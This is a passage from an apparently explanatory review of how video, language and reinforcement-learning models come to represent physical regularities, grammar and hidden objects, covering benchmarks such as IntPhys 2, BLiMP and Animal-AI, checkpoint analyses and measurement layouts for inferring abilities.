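Suppose four frames land at the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). Every step has length 1, so the speed variation is zero. The path goes straight and then turns 90 degrees, so the curvature and the angle consistency are both 45 degrees. The acceleration is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. If the last frame had landed at (3, 0), all four measures would be zero.

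Internò and colleagues used labelled videos from LikePhys, the benchmark for video generators, to choose one measurement for each encoder. They then classified the video with the larger value in each pair as the impossible one. With single encoders, this method was right on 78 to 81 per cent of LikePhys pairs, compared with 62 per cent for a linear probe on the features of one of those encoders. On IntPhys 2, its accuracy was 59 to 62 per cent, slightly higher than the 57.5 per cent from V-JEPA 2's surprise score.

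Combining the four encoders appears to give much better results. A majority vote reached 77.5 per cent on IntPhys 2, and following whichever encoder was most confident reached 93.3 per cent, close to the human score of 96.4. These figures need an independent check. If the encoders made independent errors, at least one would be right on about 98 per cent of pairs, so the confidence rule would have to pick a correct encoder almost every time there was one. The majority vote's total is also inconsistent with the paper's own breakdown, which gives it 69 to 70 per cent on easy, medium and hard scenes, because a total cannot be higher than all of its parts.

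The team describes the measurements as a correlate of plausibility and does not claim that the encoders represent physics. It also points out that a video played backwards traces the same path, so a shattered glass reassembling itself would look as regular as a glass breaking. The LikePhys results are still a reason for caution about probes, because a probe on a video model could rely on the same irregularities. The controls with repeated and shuffled frames would not reveal this, since a repeated frame has no path and shuffling makes every path irregular.

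A comparison with brain recordings shows that these measurements miss objects that are hidden from view. In one kind of test video, a single object goes behind a screen and two come out. People's EEG contains a signal that grows with the number of objects they are keeping in mind. After the violation, both this signal and the step length in one of the encoders rose. While the screen hid the object, the human signal stayed high, but the difference in the encoder's measurement fell to nearly zero. The encoder processes one frame at a time, so it has no way to keep track of a hidden object.

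## How expectations change during training

Most of the video models described so far had finished training when they were tested. Researchers can also run the same test on *checkpoints*, copies of a network saved at different points in its training, to find out when an ability appears and what else changes around that time.

Three kinds of change need to be measured separately. *Behaviour* is whether the network gets a matched pair right. *Decodability* is whether a probe can recover the relevant information from the network's activations. *Confidence* is the size of the difference between the network's responses to the two items. A surprise score can grow from 0.01 to 0.05 without the network getting any more pairs right, and a probe can recover the information long before the network's output is correct.

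### Do networks learn in the same order as children?

Psychologists have mapped the order in which infants learn about supported blocks, hidden objects and collisions. Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, compared this order with the progress of a network that predicts video frames. They tested two hypotheses about development:

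- **Stochastic optimisation.** Children adjust their knowledge to fit experience in many small, noisy steps, much as training adjusts weights. To model this, the team tested a network after each of its 180 passes through the training videos.
- **Complexity increase.** Children's knowledge becomes more complex as they grow. To model this, the team compared fully trained networks whose internal states could hold different amounts of information.

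Both versions used the same training objective:

loss = −ln p(frame | state) + β × KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The first term is the error in reproducing the frame, and the second is the divergence between posterior and prior that Piloto and colleagues had used as a measure of surprise. A large β heavily penalizes adding new detail to the state, so lowering β from 8 to 1 served as a model of growing up.

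Schulze Buschoff and colleagues made 100,000 simulated videos for each kind of event. They counted a test pair as correct if the impossible video produced the larger prediction error in most frames.

| Event | Order in infants | Network during training |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Any contact holds a block up (3 months); it must rest on top (about 5); it must overlap enough (6.5); its shape matters (12.5) | Learned three of the four rules, at about the same rate |
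| Object passing behind two joined columns | Hidden throughout (2.5 months); visible in the gap if the join is at the top (3); also visible above a low join (3.5) | Learned all three cases at about the same time |
| Collision | Every struck object moves equally far; later, tall objects do not move at all (about 8 months) | Made neither mistake at any point |

Neither hypothesis reproduced the infants' order for any of the three events. The evidence against the complexity hypothesis is weaker, because on support events the network with β at 8 did about as well as the one with β at 1. The limit may have been too loose to make the "younger" networks fail.

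The collision results are more informative. Infants who think tall objects cannot move are more surprised by the correct outcome than by the wrong one, so a network at the same stage would score well below 50 per cent. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that infants pick up this mistake when they start to move around, because most of the tall things they meet are walls and furniture. Their network did not have this experience of moving around.

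Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also discuss a 2019 study by Binz and Endres in which networks did match the infants' order, for support and hidden objects. Binz and Endres used simpler networks and two-dimensional scenes, gave the networks the correct answers during training, and limited the complexity of the weights instead of the internal states. It is still unclear which of these differences produced the match.

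### Training on what a child sees

If children's mistakes come from their surroundings, a network might need similar surroundings to learn as they do. Researchers at New York University trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They tested only the final model. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports that it scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, the score expected from guessing.

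Training on other videos helped little. V-JEPA scored 54 per cent after training on 128 hours of instructional videos from the internet, and a VideoMAE trained on SAYCam scored 53 per cent. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52 per cent. The researchers concluded that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and suggested that children also learn from their own movements.

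However, these scores are poor evidence about whether one kind of video is better training data than another. Random guessing on 506 pairs would usually score between about 46 and 54 per cent, so even the best model's score may be due to chance.

An easier test gave a more positive result. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used BabyView, 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children. Their network receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from a frame less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. In the physics test, a hand moves one or two objects, and the network receives the starting frame and the hand's new position. Its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true outcome than to the starting frame.

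The network trained on BabyView got almost everything right in nearly all categories. So did V-JEPA 2 when trained on internet video, but not when trained on BabyView. The children's recordings therefore contain enough information to learn what a moving hand does to objects, though not every training method extracts it. The test covers only very short events and omits object permanence, so these results do not contradict the poor results on IntPhys 2.

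Aw and colleagues also tested checkpoints. To compare abilities measured on different scales, they calculated how much of the eventual improvement the network had already made:

share of gain = (score at checkpoint − floor) / (best score − floor)

On a test with two possible answers, guessing scores 50 per cent on average, so if the network's best score is 100 per cent, it has made 80 per cent of its gain when it reaches 90. The whole training run corresponds to about 95 days of a child's waking experience. The network made 80 per cent of its gain in judging depth after 4.6 per cent of training (roughly 4 days), in physics after 8.7 per cent (roughly 8 days), in tracking motion after 17.4 per cent (roughly 17 days) and in separating objects from their background after 69.8 per cent (roughly 66 days).

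The team warns against treating this as a clear order of development, because the tests differ in difficulty. Depth and physics scores rose steeply and peaked early, but a harder physics test might well have placed that ability later.

### Agreement and confidence without accuracy

Xu and Cai tracked their global surprise score and the local score for patches that show the violation over the 83,250 steps of training a small V-JEPA on BabyView. They defined *agreement* as the share of pairs on which the two scores give the same answer, right or wrong.

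On Physical Concepts, agreement fell from about 89 per cent before training to about 59 per cent at step 12,000, then returned to about 89 per cent by the end of training. Accuracy on the same pairs was still near 50 per cent at that point. On the original IntPhys, local accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to the mid-50s.

An untrained network has not learned what to expect of objects, so its 89 per cent agreement cannot reflect competence. Two scores agree on a pair even when both are wrong, and at the early checkpoint that Xu and Cai analysed pair by pair, more than half of the agreements were shared errors.

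The way the scores are calculated suggests why agreement starts so high. If f is the fraction of patches in which the violation is visible, then

global score = f × local score + (1 − f) × score elsewhere

Elsewhere in the picture, the possible and impossible videos look nearly the same, so an untrained network should make nearly the same errors on both, and the score there should be close to zero. The global score then has the same sign as the local one, even if that sign is wrong.

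Suppose the violation covers 6 of 196 patches and the local score is 0.05. If the score elsewhere is zero, the global score is about 0.0015, which agrees in sign with the local score. If training shifts the score elsewhere to −0.01, the global score becomes about −0.008 and the signs disagree. Xu and Cai illustrate an example in which the scores away from the violation turned negative during training and later returned to zero. If this happened in many pairs, it would explain both the fall in agreement and the recovery.

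The low point may also be due more to the training schedule than to learning about objects. During the first 11,100 steps, the training program gradually increased the *learning rate*, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Agreement was lowest soon after the learning rate reached its maximum. Training a second network with a different schedule would show whether changing the schedule moves the low point.

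Confidence changed differently. Xu and Cai measured it as the average surprise score over the pairs that both measures got right. Local confidence rose during training, while global confidence stayed low. But a rise is hard to interpret when the average leaves out the wrong answers. Suppose the local scores on four pairs are 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.01 at one checkpoint, and 0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.05 at a later one. Confidence on the correct pairs has increased fivefold, but so has the size of the wrong scores, and accuracy is still 50 per cent. Reporting the average size of the wrong scores as well would show whether this happened.

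### Grammar: internal structure before correct answers

Researchers have been able to follow internal changes more closely in language models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, a widely used collection of such pairs, covers many points of English grammar.

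Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical links, for example by connecting a verb to its object. The team measured this structure by how often the best head for each kind of link picked out the right word. To date a sudden change in any measure f, they looked for the time t with the sharpest upward bend:

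[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If a score goes from 0.55 to 0.56 in one interval and from 0.56 to 0.66 in the next, the bend at the middle point is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

The model's prediction error dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in all three training runs. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and BLiMP accuracy began to climb soon afterwards.

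Scores based on right and wrong answers can make gradual learning look sudden. If a model's preference for the correct sentence rises steadily from slightly negative to slightly positive, its answer switches from wrong to right all at once. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with continuous measures and still found the sudden changes.

The order of events suggests that the model needs the structure for grammar, but does not prove it. Chen and colleagues tested the idea by changing the training objective:

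loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of general language tasks. Random guessing scores 0.50 on BLiMP.

| Attention structure | Prediction error | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
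| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by seven points and removed the sudden rise in that accuracy. This is stronger evidence than changing a finished network would give, since a finished network may depend on a structure only because its other parts developed around it. But calling the structure "necessary" for grammar goes too far, because the suppressed model remained well above chance and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. Its prediction error and GLUE score also got worse, so part of the lost accuracy may reflect general damage.

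Encouraging more structure left grammatical accuracy on BLiMP unchanged and made the model much worse at predicting words. Suppressing the structure briefly at the start gave a slight advantage, which faded with longer training. After longer suppression, the structure no longer appeared suddenly, as it usually does, even once the penalty used to suppress it was removed.

### Decodable before the output is right

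He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, compared probes with model outputs at the same checkpoints. A language model ends with a *readout*, a table with one row of numbers for every *token*, a word or piece of a word. The model scores a token by multiplying its row, w, with the final list of activations, h. Its choice between "are" and "is" depends on

margin = h · (w_are − w_is)

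Suppose the first of two activations is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, while the second is always 0.2. A probe can get every case right by reading the first activation. The model chooses "are" when the margin, its score for "are" minus its score for "is", is positive. If the row for "are" minus the row for "is" is (0, 0.5), the margin is 0.1 for both kinds of subject, so the model always chooses "are" and is right half the time. If training changes this difference to (0.4, 0.1), the margin becomes 0.42 for plural subjects and −0.38 for singular ones, and the model gets both cases right.

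He and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Pythia-6.9B, a language model with public checkpoints. By step 512, less than 0.5% of the way through training, a linear probe classified the subjects of simple sentences as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's words or random numbers also stayed near chance, so the probe's success did not come from surface cues or from its own ability to fit data.

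The team attributes such gaps partly to a readout that develops more slowly than the rest of the model. To test this, they combined the activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. In Pythia-1B, a smaller version, pairing early activations with a later readout improved next-token prediction on ordinary text. But on the agreement test in Pythia-6.9B, no readout from any other intermediate checkpoint raised accuracy above chance at step 512, so the activations probably had to change too before the model could choose the right verb.

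Experiments on small models give better evidence that the readout affects timing. He and colleagues trained three models with 31 million weights that differed only in how fast the readout learned. For predicting how common the next token would be, the gap between probe and output closed by step 1,024 with the normal and faster readouts, but not until step 2,048 with the slowest. The three models ended with almost the same prediction error. When the team halved the period over which the learning rate builds up, the readout's features still peaked at the same time, which counts against the training schedule as the explanation. The team ran each setting only once and did not test models this small on subject-verb agreement.

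### Features that change after accuracy levels off

Internal changes can also continue after behaviour has stopped improving. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked individual features in three language models using a *crosscoder*, a network that learns to describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Because the list is shared, researchers can follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next.

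To find out which features matter for grammar, they estimated the effect of setting each one to zero on the model's preference for the correct word. This is the feature's *indirect effect*, IE. They then compared checkpoints using the *relative indirect effect*:

RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / sum of |IE| over all the checkpoints compared

In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50 per cent after 128 million tokens of training text to over 90 per cent after 4 billion, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. The features behind it kept changing:

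| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, many of the important features responded to particular words or word fragments, while later ones more often responded to grammatical categories. BLOOM, a multilingual model, changed in a similar way. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens of training, its accuracy on agreement stayed about the same, but different languages came to share more of their most important features, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet.

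RelIE does not show whether a feature helps or harms. A feature that raises the preference for the correct word by 0.3 at one checkpoint and lowers it by 0.3 at another scores 0.5 at both, as if its role had stayed the same. The indirect effects are gradient-based estimates, which Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge do not guarantee a causal role. They also acknowledge that naming the features by reading the text that activated them most strongly is partly subjective. Even so, they show that a model can use a different set of features to reach the same accuracy on agreement, a difference that a test of behaviour alone would miss.

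## Animal-AI: animal cognition tests for embodied agents

Researchers tested the networks described so far on prepared scenes and sentences. An *embodied agent* acts through a body, real or simulated, and perceives from that body's position. Its failures are hard to interpret, a problem that Piaget's critics also raised about infants. An agent may fail to fetch hidden food because it no longer expects the food to be there, or because it fell off a ramp on the way.

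Researchers have tried to separate these explanations using a simulated arena called Animal-AI. They pair tests of object permanence with control tasks that need similar movements, and they fit statistical models that estimate several abilities at once from an agent's successes and failures.

### The arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced the arena, which is modelled on the set-ups psychologists use to test animals. It is a square 40 units wide, and the agent is a ball one unit across that has a single forward view and senses its own speed. Green and yellow balls are food. Touching a red zone ends the episode with a penalty, and the reward falls over time, so the agent does best by going straight to the food. The other objects are walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks.

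Experimenters can't assume that an artificial agent wants food or knows how to walk round a wall, as they usually can with a chimpanzee, so the designers also supplied a practice arena where agents could learn these basics.

The arena's first large use was the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in 2019. More than 60 entrants built agents for tasks they had not seen (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*). The organisers later released the 900 tasks in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. In level 1 the agent only has to go to visible food, level 8 tests object permanence, and level 10 tests tool use.

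### A ball that rolls away in the dark

Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*, presented O-PIAAGETS, a much larger battery that tests only object permanence. It has over 13,000 tasks that require object permanence and over 250,000 simpler ones that help rule out other explanations for a pass or a failure.

One of its tasks comes from an experiment with day-old chicks:

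1. The agent cannot move yet. It watches the food roll away from the centre of the arena.
2. The lights go out while the food is still equally far from both sides. In the dark, the food rolls to one side and ends up behind a wall.
3. The lights come back on, and the food is out of sight. In some versions there is only one wall that could hide it.
4. The agent can now move, and passes if it reaches the food in time.

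Two other tasks come from a set of tests for primates. In the cup task, food drops behind one of three walls, and the agent has to choose which of three ramps to climb. In the grid task, food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. The three tasks and their controls rule out several ways of passing or failing that have nothing to do with object permanence.

| What the agent may be doing | Task that exposes it | Why |
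|---|---|---|
| It cannot reach food or does not seek it | The same layout with the food in view | It fails here too |
| It heads for the place where it last saw the food | Chick task with the lights out | The last sighting was midway between the two sides |
| It heads behind the largest wall | Cup and grid tasks | The cup walls are equally wide, and the grid has holes instead of walls |
| It tries every hiding place in turn | Cup task | The ramps lead into a cup but not out again, so the first choice decides |
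| It always turns the same way | All three tasks | The position of the food varies |

Passing one task is therefore weak evidence of object permanence. The evidence is much stronger if an agent passes all three, but the agent could still be combining shortcuts. For example, it could go to where it last saw the food and, if the food isn't there, try the largest wall. That rule would pass the cup and grid tasks and many of the chick tasks. Further tasks could show that the agent is using this rule, but a rule with enough exceptions added becomes hard to distinguish from object permanence.

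### Ten trained agents and thirty children

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave these tasks to agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. They trained five agents with PPO, which adjusts the agent's choice of actions directly, and five with Dreamer-v3, which also learns a world model and uses its predictions. The agents trained on different mixtures of tasks for between 2 and 10 million steps.

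The agents faced 4,202 tasks, of which 1,830 required object permanence. For comparison, the team ran agents that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The rule-following agent approached any food in view, avoided red zones and went round walls, but had no memory. Thirty children aged four to seven played a small selection of the tasks, including 38 that required object permanence.

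The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. "Dreamer 1" trained only on basic tasks, such as going round a wall. "Dreamer 3" also trained on the control tasks with visible food.

| Task | Random | Rule-following | Dreamer 1 | Dreamer 3 | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 34 | 99 | 80 | 18 | 99 |
| Cup, food visible | 13 | 42 | 4 | 1 | 47 |
| Cup, food hidden | 7 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 61 |
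| Grid, food visible | 9 | 58 | 44 | 70 | 71 |
| Grid, food hidden | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 69 |
| Chick, food visible | 7 | 68 | 13 | 41 | 71 |
| Chick, food hidden | 3 | 49 | 7 | 21 | 68 |

The grid task provides the clearest evidence against object permanence in a trained agent. Dreamer 3 reached visible food about as often as the children, but almost never found hidden food. Its failures on the cup task are much weaker evidence, because it could not reach the food there even when the food was visible. No PPO agent passed more than 5 per cent of any kind of hidden-food task.

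Dreamer 3 also did far worse than Dreamer 1 on the basic tasks, although it had trained on them too. Its later training may have overwritten what it learned earlier. The team trained only one agent on each mixture, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap was due to chance.

The rule-following agent found the hidden food in almost half of the chick tasks without remembering anything, but it scored 4 per cent on the grid tasks. The children's 68 per cent on the chick tasks is therefore less impressive than their 69 per cent on the grid tasks.

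Overall scores would have hidden most of this. The children passed 74 per cent of their tests and the rule-following agent passed 43 per cent, but those totals cover different mixtures of tasks. Hidden-food cup tasks made up more than a third of the agents' tests and only about a fifth of the children's.

Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence. They limited their conclusion about the agents to the settings and training mixtures they had used, which is sensible because many of the trained agents failed the controls.

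### Language models in the same arena

In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues connected the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to Animal-AI. Each model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script. "Go(10)" moves the agent forward about ten units, "Turn(-90)" turns it left, and "Think" lets the model reason in words. After the script ran, the model received a new picture and wrote another, up to 30 times.

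The team used 40 tasks, four from each level, which 59 children aged six to ten had played in an earlier study. Every model tried each task three times. The models passed some tasks in levels 1 and 2 and a few in levels 5, 6 and 8. The children did clearly better overall, and none of the models beat the ten best competition agents on any level. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no notable difference on the first three levels.

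These results are a poor measure of the models' understanding of objects. A model received no pictures while its script was running, so it could turn 180 degrees without seeing food that it passed halfway round. In a level 8 task, it could fail to see the food disappear. The models also often lined up with the food, narrowly missed it and had to turn back, which used up their limited number of scripts. The children and the competition agents could correct their course at every moment. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks, controlling the agent may be harder than the cognitive problem.

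More recent work outside Animal-AI suggests how large this effect can be. Bugaud (2026) gave language models behavioural tests designed for rodents, drawn in text characters. One model's score ranged from 20 to 57 per cent when only the interface changed. Models with published weights scored well below approximate reference values for rodents, while the leading commercial models closed the gap. It is therefore unwise to treat the 2024 results as a limit on language models in general. *RobotWorld* (2026) tests five current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 84 physical tasks that they carry out by calling robot tools.

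### Inferring abilities from passes and failures

Comparing Dreamer 3's results with visible and hidden food separates two possible causes of failure, but tasks can make many more demands. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for handling them together. Researchers first annotate every task with its demands, such as how far away the food is and how long it stays hidden. A statistical model called a *measurement layout* then connects these demands to the agent's abilities and its chance of success.

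In the basic form, with one demand,

P(success) = σ(ability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Ability has the same units as demand. If an agent's memory ability is 7 seconds and the food stays hidden for 7 seconds, the chance of success is σ(0) = 50 per cent. The chance is 88 per cent if the food is hidden for 5 seconds and 12 per cent if it is hidden for 9. The estimated ability is therefore the competence boundary for that demand.

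The formula resembles *item response theory*, which test designers use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a measurement layout differs because each task's demands are known in advance, so the model can use one agent's results and doesn't need a large population of test-takers to establish which tasks are hard.

When a task needs several abilities and none can make up for another, the layout multiplies the chances. For memory and navigation,

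P(success) = σ(memory − time hidden) × σ(navigation − distance)

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agent A has a memory ability of 7 and a navigation ability of 3, while agent B has a memory ability of 3 and a navigation ability of 7. These numbers are invented, with time in seconds and distance in arbitrary units. Both agents attempt four tasks.

| Time hidden | Distance | Agent A | Agent B |
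|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 1 | 78% | 12% |
| 1 | 5 | 12% | 78% |
| 5 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Average | | 47% | 47% |

For example, agent A's chance of success on the second task is σ(7 − 5) × σ(3 − 1) = 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78. Both agents average 47 per cent, although A fails when the food is far away and B fails when it stays hidden for a long time. On a new task with a time of 4 and a distance of 2, A should succeed 70 per cent of the time and B 27 per cent, whereas using the average would give 47 per cent for both.

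When a task has two demands, here distance and how long the food is hidden, the competence boundary is a curve. At a distance of 1, agent A has an even chance of success when the food is hidden for 6.7 seconds. At a distance of 2, that time falls to 6.2 seconds. At distances of 3 or more, A has less than an even chance, however briefly the food is hidden.

In practice, researchers know the results and must infer the abilities from them. Suppose an unknown agent passes the second task and fails the third. The probability of this is 0.78 × 0.88 = 0.69 for agent A and 0.12 × 0.22 = 0.03 for agent B, so these two results are about 26 times as likely for agent A. Bayes' rule turns such comparisons into a probability for each possible combination of abilities. Burden and colleagues start by treating a wide range of abilities as possible, then use a sampling program to find the combinations that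 best fit all the results. The program gives an average and a standard deviation for each ability.

The first and last tasks in the table do not distinguish A from B. A battery in which every demand rises together has the same weakness. To separate memory from navigation, it needs some tasks with short distances and long waits, and others with the reverse.

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, using 69 simple food-finding tasks. They estimated navigation on a scale up to 5.3 and vision on a scale up to 1.9. One entrant passed 36 per cent of the tasks, with estimates of 0.25 for navigation and 1.07 for vision. Another passed 39 per cent, with estimates of 1.65 for navigation and 0.31 for vision. The first seems weaker at navigation and the second at vision, which their similar overall scores don't show. But the uncertainty is large, as each difference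 is no more than about one and a half standard deviations.

### Who chooses the demands?

Researchers choose how to calculate a task's demands, and these choices determine much of the result. In the Olympics layout, food behind the agent counts as 1.5 times as far away as food in front. For object permanence, the demand is the number of hiding places multiplied by the time the object is out of sight. This treats four places for three seconds as exactly as demanding as twelve places for one second, which may be true of only some agents.

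The basic formula's predictions depend on the units. If an agent's ability is 20 metres and the food is 18 metres away, the formula gives a σ(2) = 88 per cent chance of success. In centimetres it gives σ(200), which is practically certain success. The published Olympics layout has a related problem. It caps visual ability at 1.9, the top of the demand scale, so the chance of seeing even the largest food cannot exceed σ(1.9) = 87 per cent. Yet five entrants passed 99 per cent of the tasks. Fitting the steepness of the curve would help, but that requires more information.

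*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) avoids the dependence on units by using the logarithm of ability divided by demand. It also points out that a single agent's high success rate on memory tasks could mean that the agent has a good memory or that memory matters little in those tasks, and that agent's results alone cannot show which. Researchers also cannot estimate the steepness of the curve and the scale of the abilities separately. They have to fix some of these values by assumption.

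They also have to decide how demands combine. In the workplace study, the weakest required ability limits performance. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of five demands, multiplying those chances gives a 59 per cent chance of success, while the weakest-ability rule gives 90 per cent. The two rules would therefore give quite different estimates of ability from the same failures.

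A common set of scales leaves fewer decisions to the designer of each test, though someone still has to choose which scales to include. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses general demand scales to annotate tasks for language models, then predicts whether a model will succeed on individual tasks that it has not attempted.

### How well the profiles predict

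Nobody knows the true abilities of the Olympics entrants, so Burden and colleagues tested the method on 30 simulated agents whose abilities they had set. Half the team invented the agents and generated their results on O-PIAAGETS tasks. The other half, who did not know how the agents worked, built a layout and tried to recover the agents' profiles. They described about three quarters of the agents correctly, including most of those that had object permanence but a single weakness, such as trouble with ramps.

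They then predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting and scored the predictions with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a pass and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The baseline predicted each agent's average success rate for every task. The layout scored better than the baseline for 21 of the 30 agents, the same for 4 and worse for 5. For an agent that nearly always failed when a red zone was present, the layout scored 0.067 and the baseline 0.250.

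The average is an easy baseline to beat because it ignores everything known about a task. A fairer comparison is with a method that uses the same annotations but doesn't try to infer abilities. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) made this comparison for language-model agents in simulated social situations. The measurement layouts predicted about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. For some agents, every method did worse than the baseline. The study also kept only the demands associated with lower scores, so what counted as a demand depended partly on the results.

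A measurement layout gives a reason for each prediction, so it can be useful even when another method predicts better, as long as those reasons are correct.

### When the layout leaves something out

One simulated agent passed the cup tasks but failed the grid and chick tasks. The layout had no variable for the type of task, but it had one for platforms, which were present in every object-permanence task except the cup tasks. Its estimates of the agent's abilities were therefore low for both object permanence and handling platforms. Its predictions were almost perfect, with a Brier score of 0.012, compared with 0.250 for predicting the average. But they would probably be wrong for a cup task with a platform, since platforms coincided with failure only because of how the battery was built.

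Another agent usually failed when a wall was very green. The layout did not include colour, so the team instead inferred a slight problem with red zones. The typical error in estimating object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout and 0.28 across all 30 agents. With real agents, researchers cannot know in advance whether behaviour depends only on those features.

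The layout's most serious mistake was to rate two agents as having full object permanence when they always went to where they had last seen the food. The battery included tasks that expose this shortcut, but only 36 of its more than 2,000 tasks were chick tasks that required object permanence, and the shortcut failed in only some of those, so the few failures looked like noise among the many passes.

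Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tasks more weight. Researchers could also annotate whether the food is still where the agent last saw it, then use the layout to estimate how much an agent depends on that rule. Both remedies require someone to think of the shortcut first. A probe might also help distinguish the two kinds of agent. During the blackout task, an agent that follows the rule should keep the food's last visible position in memory, while an agent with object permanence should represent the food behind the wall.

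## Maps and plans inside navigation and Sokoban agents

Behavioural tests could not always show whether an Animal-AI agent kept track of hidden food or followed a rule that usually led to it. Researchers have directly examined the memory of two other agents, one that finds its way through unfamiliar houses and one that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Both learned by reinforcement learning, without being told to build a map or make a plan.

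### A navigator that senses only its own movement

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent would form a map if it had little else to navigate by. At each step, their agent receives the goal's position and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started. It has no camera or sense of touch. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Its memory is a set of 3,072 numbers, which it updates at every step and which are reset before each new trip.

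The researchers trained the agent in simulated copies of real buildings and tested it on 1,008 routes in 18 buildings that were new to it. It reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. They also measured path efficiency:

efficiency = length of the shortest path / length of the path taken (0 if the agent fails)

The blind agent averaged 62.9 per cent, close to the 62.5 per cent an agent scores for travelling 16 metres when 10 would do. An agent following a hand-written rule to head for the goal and follow any wall in its way averaged only 46 per cent, even though the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall. An agent with a depth camera averaged 83 per cent.

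The blind agent spent most of its time beside walls, although training rewarded it for reaching the goal quickly. It can detect an obstacle only by bumping into it, when a forward move doesn't change its position as usual. A linear probe of the agent's memory was 98 per cent accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision, and 96 per cent accurate using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers. An agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes and did not follow walls, but it failed every trip in a new building. Following walls therefore seems to be a way of coping with an unknown layout.

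The agent also needs a long memory. It almost never reached the goal when it could use only the latest observation. Its performance improved with longer memory, up to 1,000 steps, in which it typically covers 89 metres.

### Decoding a floor plan

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from it showing where the agent could and could not walk. The decoder only had to predict the area within 2.5 metres of places the agent had visited. They scored each predicted plan by comparing it with the true one, dividing the area marked as open floor in both plans by the area marked as open floor in at least one. If each plan has 100 squares of open floor and they share 49, the score is 49/151, or about 32 per cent.

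The average score was 32.5 per cent. It was 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same routes, so training made the memory more informative. But the decoder also supplied some of the plan itself. If the agent had travelled along one wall, the decoder often drew a second, parallel wall that the agent might never have touched, because the decoder had learned from its training buildings that corridors have two walls.

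### Giving the memory to a second agent

In 1973, Emil Menzel published an experiment in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the route. Wijmans and colleagues adapted this idea:

1. The first agent travels from a starting point to a goal.
2. A second agent of the same design begins at the same starting point, with the first agent's final memory in place of a blank one.
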